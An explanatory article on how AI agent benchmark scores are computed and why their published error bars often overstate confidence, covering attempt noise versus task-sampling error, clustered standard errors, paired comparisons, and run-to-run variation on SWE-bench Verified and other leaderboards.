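# Overstated confidence in published agent evaluation results

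## How an agent's score is produced and what its error bars mean

An AI agent is a language model that does a job in many steps, using software tools and responding to their results. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such jobs with a way to check each result, and an agent's score is usually the percentage of jobs it completes. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and outside evaluators use them to judge what a model can do.

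An agent's score is an estimate, because the test set often has no more than about a hundred tasks and an agent that completes a task on one run may fail it on the next. Many published results omit this uncertainty or include an error bar that covers only part of it, which makes a lead of two or three points look more certain than it is. Other error bars are too wide for the question being asked. Knowing how a score is produced and where errors enter helps distinguish these cases.

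### From one task to a score

A task is one problem in a benchmark, with its environment and its test of success. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two widely used sets of coding tasks. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a problem report from a real Python project, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Terminal-Bench sets longer technical jobs, such as building a Linux kernel from source. A good automated check examines the state the agent leaves behind. For example, it confirms that a flight reservation exists in the database instead of relying on the agent's statement that it booked the flight.

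To act as an agent, a model needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. Any score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

An attempt is one try by an agent at one task, and a run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. Attempts at the same task can end differently because a language model picks its words partly at random, and a small early difference can change the rest of a long attempt. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list further causes outside the model: tool errors, slow or overloaded online services, time limits, and graders that match answers loosely. Attempt noise is the resulting variation in the score.

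The evaluator calculates an agent's score by finding its success rate on each task and averaging these rates over all tasks. This score estimates pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. A measure of consistency can be much lower than pass@1 on the same data. For example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

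In a hypothetical benchmark of 89 tasks, an agent makes five attempts at each task and succeeds on 65% of the 445 attempts.

### Two quantities behind one number

The 65% can be an estimate of two different things. Benchmark accuracy is the agent's true success rate on these 89 tasks, the average it would approach over endless repeated runs. Generalized accuracy is its true success rate across the wider population of tasks that the benchmark is meant to represent. Both terms come from *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

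Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are both legitimate targets. A team that reruns the same test suite after every change to its agent needs benchmark accuracy, because it wants to know whether performance on that suite has changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving knowledge test with public questions, where the candidate has to know only those questions. But few people care about 89 particular software problems for their own sake. Someone who reads a score as evidence that one model is better at programming is treating it as a measure of generalized accuracy.

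The point estimate is 65% in both cases, but the uncertainty is very different because generalized accuracy is also subject to task-sampling error. The benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and a different selection might have been easier or harder for this agent.

### The variance of an average score

Statisticians measure sampling error by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of an estimate's variance is its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to sampling. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. For an average over many tasks, the interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) to either side of the estimate, and that distance is the margin of error.

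Suppose the agent's long-run success rate on task i is pᵢ. One attempt then yields a 1 with probability pᵢ and a 0 otherwise, so the outcome has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This variance is largest, at 0.25, for a task the agent solves half the time, and zero for a task it always or never solves. The within-task variance, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over tasks. If the agent attempts each task N times, the variance of its observed success rate on a task around pᵢ averages W/N.

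The rates pᵢ also differ from each other, since some tasks are harder for this agent than others. Let B, the between-task variance, be their variance across the population of tasks. If the benchmark consists of M tasks drawn independently from that population, the two sources add up for each task, and averaging over M tasks divides the total by M:

**variance of the mean score = (B + W/N) / M**

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives this formula for agents in two ways, though the statistics behind it are old. The whole formula applies to generalized accuracy, but only the W/(M × N) term applies to benchmark accuracy, because the tasks stay the same and their differences in difficulty introduce no error.

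The number of tasks M divides both B and W, but the number of attempts N divides only W, so B/M remains however many attempts the evaluator runs. Repeated attempts give a more precise estimate of how the agent does on these 89 tasks, but no information about how it would do on others.

How much this matters depends on the relative size of B and W. The intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated attempts at the same task. When it is 1, the agent either always solves a given task or always fails it, so a second attempt adds no information. When it is 0, every task is equally hard for the agent, so a repeated attempt adds as much information as a new task.

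For pass-or-fail outcomes, B + W equals the success rate times the failure rate, which in the example is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. If the example's intraclass correlation is 0.6, B is 0.6 × 0.2275 = 0.1365 and W is the remaining 0.091.

| Calculation | Variance | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt noise alone, for these 89 tasks | W / (M × N) | ±2.8 |
| All 445 attempts treated as independent | (B + W) / (M × N) | ±4.4 |
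| Clustered by task, five attempts each | (B + W/N) / M | ±8.2 |
| Clustered by task, unlimited attempts | B / M | ±7.7 |
| One attempt at each task | (B + W) / M | ±9.9 |

Making five attempts instead of one reduces the margin of error for generalized accuracy from 9.9 points to 8.2. Infinitely many attempts would reduce it by only another half point.

The ±4.4 is the figure to watch for, because it comes from the most natural-looking calculation, which applies the textbook formula for a proportion to all 445 results. For generalized accuracy it is too narrow by nearly half, because the formula treats all 445 results as independent when only 89 are. For benchmark accuracy it is too wide, because the formula treats stable differences in difficulty as noise. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this error on real data from 16 models that each answered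 99 programming problems five times. The pooled interval was typically about two times too narrow for new problems and about two times too wide for the fixed set.

The mistake is easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals early in their paper and give the correct two-part variance a few pages later.

### How large the two parts are in practice

An intraclass correlation of 0.6 is within the range measured for agents. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question they used from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest came from an older model, GPT-4o, on the hardest questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. For GPT-5 on the two easier levels, the value was about 0.75. Zhou and colleagues found a median of 0.74 for models writing programs. It was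 this high because on about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five times. These models wrote each program in a single reply, without tools, and at a setting that makes output less random than usual, so the median may not apply to agents.

Mustahsan and colleagues read a high intraclass correlation as a sign of a reliable evaluation. That is fair if the concern is whether one attempt at a task predicts the next. But a high value also means that repeating the same tasks does little to narrow the error bar on generalized accuracy. Their advice on how to divide a fixed number of attempts is consistent with this. With 400 attempts and tasks that differ a lot (they assume the between-task variance B is five times the within-task variance W), 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty attempts each.

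*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a recent coding benchmark, shows both kinds of margin. Seven leading models each attempted 100 software tasks five times, nearly the same design as the invented example, except that the graders award partial credit. The 95% margins were 3.3 to 5.5 points over tasks and 0.4 to 1.9 points for attempt noise alone. A leaderboard that printed only the narrower margins would accurately show how far the scores might move in a rerun on the same tasks, but it would badly understate how far they might move on a fresh set of tasks.

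The narrower error bars are also very uncertain, because Vrdoljak and colleagues used a common method that calculates the standard deviation from only five run totals. Wang compared this method with one that uses the variation between attempts within each task. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, where every attempt had a 50% chance of success, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the within-task estimate.

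The ±0.4 that *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports for Claude Fable 5.1 looks too small. This model's scores varied more between attempts at the same task than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. The paper explains that the variation averages out across tasks, but averaging reduces it by the same factor for every model. Dividing 16.9 by the square root of 500 attempts gives a standard error of about 0.76 points, or a 95% margin of about ±1.5. The five totals most likely landed close together by chance.

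### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

In practice nobody has to estimate B and W separately to get the right interval for generalized accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a tool from the social sciences for data that come in related groups. The method starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a correction for every pair of results in the same group, so that results which rise and fall together count for less. When the group is a task and every task has the same number of attempts, the calculation boils down to this: take the agent's average sᵢ on each task, forget the individual attempts, and treat the M averages as the data. With s̄ for the overall score,

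**standard error = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (M(M − 1)) ]**

The scatter of the sᵢ already includes both B and W/N, so one formula is enough. An interval computed this way is a task-clustered interval. Miller also warns against pooling all the answers when a model has answered each question several times.

In a simulation, Milletarì and Kundu drew 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and made 20 attempts at each. The standard error was 7.3 points when they accounted for the grouping of results by task, but 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 results. The pooled figure kept shrinking as they added attempts, even though the number of tasks stayed the same.

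Many evaluators estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap instead of a formula. For a benchmark of M tasks, they draw M tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the score on that draw, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

What a bootstrap interval measures depends on what is resampled. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes the right procedure for generalized accuracy, which is to resample the tasks, here 15 of them, and keep all five attempts at each sampled task. On the same data, intervals computed over attempts were typically about 1.5 times narrower. The word "bootstrap" in a footnote therefore doesn't guarantee that an interval covers task-sampling error.

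Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many tasks, since the formula gives the same answer. With few tasks, the bootstrap can understate uncertainty. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data-analysis cases, reports a simulation in which nominal 95% bootstrap intervals covered the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. Intervals based on the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error, covered it 93% to 95% of the time. The bootstrap's shortfall is small compared with the error from pooling attempts.

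### Comparing two agents

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know which of two agents is better, and the error margins on the separate scores are a poor guide to that. If both agents worked on the same tasks, they share much of the task-sampling error. A hard selection of tasks will usually lower both scores and change the gap between them very little. Wang compares the agents to two students. If one scored 50% on this year's exam and the other 60% on last year's, the older exam may have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both sat the same exam.

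A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working task by task. Let dᵢ be the first agent's average on task i minus the second agent's, and d̄ the mean of these differences. The standard error of the lead has the same form as before, with differences in place of scores:

**standard error of the lead = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (M(M − 1)) ]**

In Miller's equivalent formula, the squared standard error of the lead is SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂, where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two agents' own standard errors and r is the correlation between their task scores. The more the same tasks are hard for both agents, the more the last term reduces the standard error of the lead.

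Suppose a second agent scores 58% on the 89 invented tasks, again with five attempts each and an intraclass correlation of 0.6. Its margin is 8.5 points. The two agents' intervals, 56.8 to 73.2 for the first and 49.5 to 66.5 for the second, overlap widely. However, if the two agents' task scores have a correlation of 0.8, the paired margin on the seven-point lead is 5.3 points, and the lead is statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 8.3 points and the lead is not significant. The threshold is a correlation of about 0.65. A reader cannot tell which case applies from the two published scores or their intervals.

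Checking whether the two intervals overlap is too strict a test even without pairing. The intervals separate only if the lead exceeds the sum of the margins, almost 17 points. Two independent scores are rarely both off by their full margins in opposite directions, so the correct unpaired margin for the lead is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, 11.8 points.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* includes pairs of models whose score intervals overlap, and the paired interval for their difference excludes zero in some cases but not others. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% ± 4.3, so their intervals overlap slightly, but the paired interval for the 6.5-point lead runs from 1.6 to 10.5 and excludes zero. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at 67.3% and 63.7%, also have overlapping intervals, but their paired interval runs from −1.4 to +9.7 and includes zero. This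 doesn't show that the two models are equal, because the data are consistent with a nine-point lead for Opus 5.5 as well as a small lead for Astra. Pairing narrows the interval less for these two models because they are good at different tasks, with a correlation of only 0.42 between their task scores.

Extra attempts help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Pairing removes much of the variation in task difficulty, so a larger share of the remaining noise is attempt noise, which averaging can reduce. Wang examined over 100,000 pairs of models and found that attempt noise usually exceeds task noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two models typically need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. A paired test needs a difference of about 8 points, or only 2 to 4 if the evaluator also averages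 many answers to each problem.

That result comes from tests with right or wrong answers and from models that are mostly similar to each other. In the comparison between Opus 5.5 and Astra, five attempts had already achieved most of the reduction in the margin of error that repeated attempts can provide. The two models' run-to-run margins combine to about 2.4 points, while the paired margin is about 5.5 points. Unlimited further attempts would reduce the paired margin only to about 5 points.

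### Benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample

The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a defined population. Hardly any benchmarks are built that way. Milletarì and Kundu call the assumption a modelling choice and add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Zhou and colleagues simply took the most recent problems from a practice site for programmers. Vrdoljak and colleagues picked their 100 tasks because current leading models found them difficult, so Claude Fable 5.1's score of 46.5% is weak evidence of how often it would succeed at ordinary software work.

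All 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* come from 17 engineers. If tasks by the same engineer resemble each other, the benchmark contains fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the clustering argument applies again, with tasks grouped by engineer. Measuring the effect on the standard error would require the data, but the effect can be large. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. On another reading test, RACE-H, it added 10%.

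*Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues' systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, suggests that builders often choose material because it is easy to get, and that few quantify even the errors they could. According to a later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on this kind of convenience sampling, and that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

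A task-clustered interval is still the better choice for a claim about ability in general. It shows how far the score would move if someone assembled another set of tasks in the same way. It does not measure bias, the difference between tasks assembled that way and the work a reader has in mind, and adding more such tasks does not reduce that bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) tested this by sampling user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of other responses, then analysing the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value far less than 95% of the time.

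## SWE-bench Verified: scores from a single run

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 tasks, each a problem report, or issue, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three checking each task for a clear description and fair tests.

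According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark became a standard metric in the releases of leading models. OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, mainly because models may have been trained on SWE-bench Verified's tasks. Sampling error also affects every SWE-bench Verified score that developers have published, though it played no part in OpenAI's decision.

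Most SWE-bench Verified scores come from a single run. Researchers label them pass@1, the probability that an agent solves a task in one attempt, but a score from one run is only the share of the 500 tasks that the agent solved that time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much this share varies between runs when nothing else changes.

### Ten runs of the same agents

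Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one they wrote called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, which developers had used to train DeepSWE-preview.

They also used two temperature settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word). One setting was the developer's suggested value for each model, and the other was 0, at which the model always takes the token it rates most probable. That makes 12 configurations. Ten runs of each gave 60,000 attempts, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

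| Model and temperature | nano-agent: mean score (run standard deviation) | R2E-Gym: mean score (run standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 23.9% (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4% (1.2) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 34.4% (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% (1.0) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 34.9% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8% (1.6) | 35.4% (1.7) |

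The best and worst of the ten runs for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement from 31% to 33%, based on one run of each version, could be due entirely to variation between runs.

The conclusion is right, but the gap between the best and worst runs is an awkward measure of noise because it grows with the number of runs. For ten runs, it is typically about three standard deviations. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so a single run usually scores within about 3 points of the agent's long-run average on these tasks. The scores of two single runs have to differ by about 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant, even if the claim is only about these 500 tasks.

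### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

In the experiment, the agent's scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as before, although in theory it should do the same thing every time at that setting. Bjarnason and colleagues add that the variation sometimes increased. This is less certain, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is off by about a quarter, so a rise from 0.7 to 1.2 could be chance.

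The remaining variation comes from how computers round the results of arithmetic. The rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can change with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher.

Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score, from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. These differences are far larger than the attempt noise. They would also hold for new tasks of the same kind. Even if the two nano-agent scores came from single runs on two unrelated sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error on their 11-point difference would be only about 5.4 points. Setting the temperature to 0 for reproducibility may therefore lower the score without making it reproducible.

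A single different token can affect the rest of an attempt because each token the model generates depends on all the tokens before it. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference between two attempts was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, both at the very start of an attempt.

One task shows how such a difference can decide the outcome. It asks for a small addition to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The change should let programmers loop directly over a Paginator, the component that splits a long list into pages. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code.

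In the first attempt, the agent searched only the file where it assumed the class was. It was the right file, but the agent put the new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. In the second attempt, the agent searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code, found the right place and passed.

The example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates. Nearly all attempts diverge early, yet most pairs of attempts at the same task end the same way. We can calculate how often they end differently from the standard deviation between runs. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at its suggested temperature, the standard deviation of 1.1 points implies a within-task variance W of 500 × 0.011², or about 0.06. Two attempts at the same task therefore end differently with probability 2W, or about 12%.

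Bjarnason and colleagues expect the variation to be larger on longer tasks, because a small difference has more steps in which to grow. That is plausible, but they used only one benchmark and did not test this prediction. They also left out scaffolds that summarise or shorten the conversation as it goes on, which are common in commercial agents and could add more noise.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

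Repeated attempts make it possible to measure more than the average. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of m attempts, the estimates for that task are

**pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)**

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent solved a task in seven of ten attempts. Those ten attempts form 45 pairs, of which 3 contain two failures and 21 contain two successes. So pass@2 is 42/45, or 93%, and pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%. For k = 1 both measures equal the ordinary success rate of 70%.

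Bjarnason and colleagues give these figures for two agents at the suggested temperatures. The last column, derived from the others, adds the tasks that the agent solved in all five runs to those it failed in all five.

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 | Same outcome in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% | 62.6% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 72.9% |

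DeepSWE-preview solved about a third of the tasks on an average run but fewer than a sixth dependably. In the table, its pass^5 and pass@5 scores differ by 37.4 points. The paper's introduction gives a smaller figure, up to 24.9 points, for the gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

Agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface show the same pattern. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3 with GPT-5, a strong agent, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. It therefore had mixed results on about 42% of tasks, solving them in some attempts and failing in others.

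Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Neither is an error bar for pass@1, because the gap between them widens as k grows, however precisely an evaluator measures them. Pass@5 matters to a user who can try five times and recognise a correct result, and pass^5 to one who needs the agent to work every time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

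To find out how many runs would make a small improvement visible, Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard power calculation. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two agents. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power,

**runs per agent = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²**

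which comes to about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point difference requires 8.8 runs, which rounds up to 9, and a one-point difference requires 36. The number of runs quadruples when the difference halves. Their table covers the lowest, median and highest deviations they observed:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
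| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

The smallest entries need some care because the formula assumes σ is known. An evaluator can't estimate a standard deviation from a single total and can learn little about it from two. With only two or three runs, an evaluator can better estimate the noise from the variation within each task, as Wang recommends.

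The larger entries are probably too high for the strongest models. The three models in the study solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, and the score of an agent that solves most tasks can't vary as much between runs. If an agent solved 80% and had the same intraclass correlation as Devstral-2, about 0.74, its run deviation would be about 0.9 points. Detecting a one-point difference would then take about 13 runs instead of 36.

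The more serious limit is that the calculation accounts only for variation between runs. Every run uses the same 500 tasks, so σ does not reflect how these tasks differ in difficulty from others. Nine runs can establish a two-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, but not that the lead would hold on other tasks.

Devstral-2 in nano-agent shows how much this matters. Its success rate of 63.5% gives a total variance of 0.635 × 0.365, or 0.232. Of this, about 0.06 is the within-task variance W from above, which leaves 0.17 for the between-task variance B. The formula for the variance of a mean score then gives these 95% margins:

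| What the score estimates | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on these 500 tasks | ±2.2 points | ±0.7 points |
| Success rate on similar tasks | ±4.2 points | ±3.7 points |

Running an agent nine more times makes its average score about three times as precise for the benchmark's fixed set of tasks, but hardly improves that score as a measure of the agent's ability on similar tasks.

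The same limit applies to one agent's lead over another. Suppose two agents both have Devstral-2's between-task variance, and their success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.8. Even with unlimited runs, the margin of error on the lead would be 2.3 points when generalizing to similar tasks. A two-point lead would be significant in this wider sense only if the correlation were above about 0.85, and a one-point lead only if it were above 0.96. Two versions of one agent that differ in a detail of the scaffold may be that closely correlated, but models from different companies may be much less so, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

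Bjarnason and colleagues call single-run evaluation methodologically unsound. Their criticism is fair for small differences in benchmark accuracy, but one run of 500 tasks is a reasonable way to estimate generalized accuracy if the score is reported with its margin of about 4 points. Calculating that margin doesn't require repeated runs, because with one attempt per task the ordinary formula for a proportion already includes the error from both task sampling and variation between runs.

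Larger gains pass this test. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If both figures came from single runs of about 500 tasks, the unpaired margin of error on their difference is about 5 points, so the six-point rise is significant even when generalized to similar tasks. A gain of one or two points during that period would not have been significant.

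### Fifty tasks and one run

The margin is much wider when an evaluator also cuts the number of tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton University-led project that tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks with shared software. The project ran 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000. It used 50 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

They acknowledge the statistical weakness of running most evaluations once and computing no confidence intervals. They did this because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. On the 50-task subset, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 cost an average of $1,351 each, before any discount for reused text. At that rate, nine runs of all 500 tasks would cost about $120,000 for one agent.

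The project's leaderboard for the subset, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists 33 results, of which 31 come from a single run. Only the other two have error bars, which a note describes as confidence intervals that show the lowest and highest values across runs. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 61% with a bar of 7 points either way, from runs of 54% and 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24% with a bar of zero, because both runs solved 12 of the 50 tasks.

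A bar from the lowest to the highest run is not a confidence interval. With two runs, the agent's long-run score on these tasks lies between them only about half the time, since each run is about equally likely to fall above or below it. More runs make the bar longer, even though they make the average more precise. With one run the bar has no length, so the least certain scores look exact. Haiku's bar also has no length, because its two runs happened to solve 12 tasks each, though not necessarily the same 12. None of these bars includes the error from testing on only a sample of tasks.

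A confidence interval is easy to compute from one run. For a score of 60% on 50 tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or 6.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The interval would be almost as wide if the 50 tasks were used to estimate the agent's score on the full 500.

For a score of 0%, the same formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. The exact method sets the upper limit of the 95% interval at the true success rate that would give the agent a 2.5% chance of failing all 50 tasks. That rate is 7.1%, because 0.929⁵⁰ is about 2.5%, so the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

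Two results on the leaderboard are 0%. One of them is for OpenAI's o3, which also has a result of 46%. Sampling error cannot explain this gap. A mismatch between the model and one of the project's two scaffolds is a far more likely cause.

Many places in the ranking are therefore arbitrary. Six results lie between 50% and 54%, a difference of two tasks. The top result, 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort, is significantly ahead of any result at or below 50% even in an unpaired comparison, since the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points. Its 18-point lead over the results at 54% is slightly too small to be significant. Kapoor and colleagues publish the records of all attempts, so anyone could settle such cases with a paired comparison.

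Reporting the better of an agent's two runs also biases comparisons with agents run only once, because the first agent had two chances at a high score. The front page of Princeton University's *HAL* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 68%, apparently the better of its two runs, while the detailed leaderboard gives the average of 61%.

The advice of Mustahsan and colleagues to spread a fixed number of attempts over more tasks also applies here. For an agent like Devstral-2, ten runs of 50 tasks would leave a margin of error of 11.7 points for similar tasks, while one run of 500 tasks, with the same number of attempts, would leave a margin of 4.2 points. Kapoor and colleagues could not measure attempt noise because of the cost of repeated runs, but that cost did not prevent them from printing intervals.

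Princeton has since paused adding new models to study reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of their 12 measures, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's observed success rate on a task. It is 1 if all attempts at each task have the same outcome, and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time on every task.

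Outcome consistency is 1 − 4W, where W is the within-task variance. The estimate is too high when there are few attempts per task, because they can agree by chance. With five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

### Repeated attempts on other benchmarks

The limits of repetition are even clearer in Mustahsan and colleagues' data on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents. They drew 50 of its 824 questions and had eight models each answer every sampled question 64 times. GPT-5 with web search was right 77.3% of the time, with a 95% interval from 68.9% to 85.8%. Even with 3,200 answers, the margin of error was still 8.5 points. The pooled formula would have given 1.5 points, so they evidently calculated the margin over questions, which is correct.

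On FRAMES, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 to 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search. GPT-5 was the most accurate model, 13.8 points ahead of GPT-4o's 63.5%. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the correlation also rises, and by that rule GPT-5's lead should not be trusted. But whether the lead is real depends on how the two models differ on each question, which the correlation does not measure.

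Their results also show that a correlation estimated from only a few attempts can be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. Most of this decline comes from their formula, though they attribute it to regression to the mean. The formula uses the variance of the observed question averages as B without subtracting the attempt noise in those averages. An agent with two or three attempts per task will therefore look more consistent than it is.

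An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between attempts when the task is long and the grader awards partial credit. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 106 office tasks in web-based business software, often with more than 100 steps. In three attempts at handling a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on an expense claim. Shi and colleagues reset the software to the same state before each attempt, so they attribute the differences to the agents' choices.

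The average score over 106 tasks varies far less between runs than the score on a single task. For the four models that Shi and colleagues ran repeatedly, the best of three attempts at each task averaged about 8 points more than a single attempt. If scores on a task are roughly normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The 8-point gain then implies a standard deviation of about 9 or 10 points on a typical task and about 1 point for the overall score.

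The noise between attempts is small, but the top three models scored 43.9%, 43.8% and 43.2%, so it is enough to make their order meaningless even before accounting for the choice of tasks. Ranking the models by completed tasks is no more reliable, because the best models finished only 4 of the 106 tasks in full and the next best finished 2.

### Missing tasks and leaderboard rules

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but two scores on it may not cover the same ones. Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. It notes that OpenAI evaluated GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and that Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 and later releases on all 500.

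Leaving out the 16 tasks probably has little effect on a score. Epoch AI calculated that it would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every other task and none of the 16, but at least one model had already solved 11 of them. An agent that scores 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how it would do on the missing 23. The extremes are unlikely, but a claimed lead of half a point can depend on which tasks a developer left out. Comparing two agents only on the tasks that both attempted removes this problem.

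The official leaderboards do little to show the uncertainty. SWE-bench directs submitters to a public repository for its rules. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a third-party summary that covers a policy change of November 2025, a submission must include the agent's solutions in a file, a description of the system, the reasoning traces and the execution logs. The summary doesn't list repeated runs or intervals as requirements. However, the logs record the result on each task, which is enough to compute an interval over tasks or a paired comparison.

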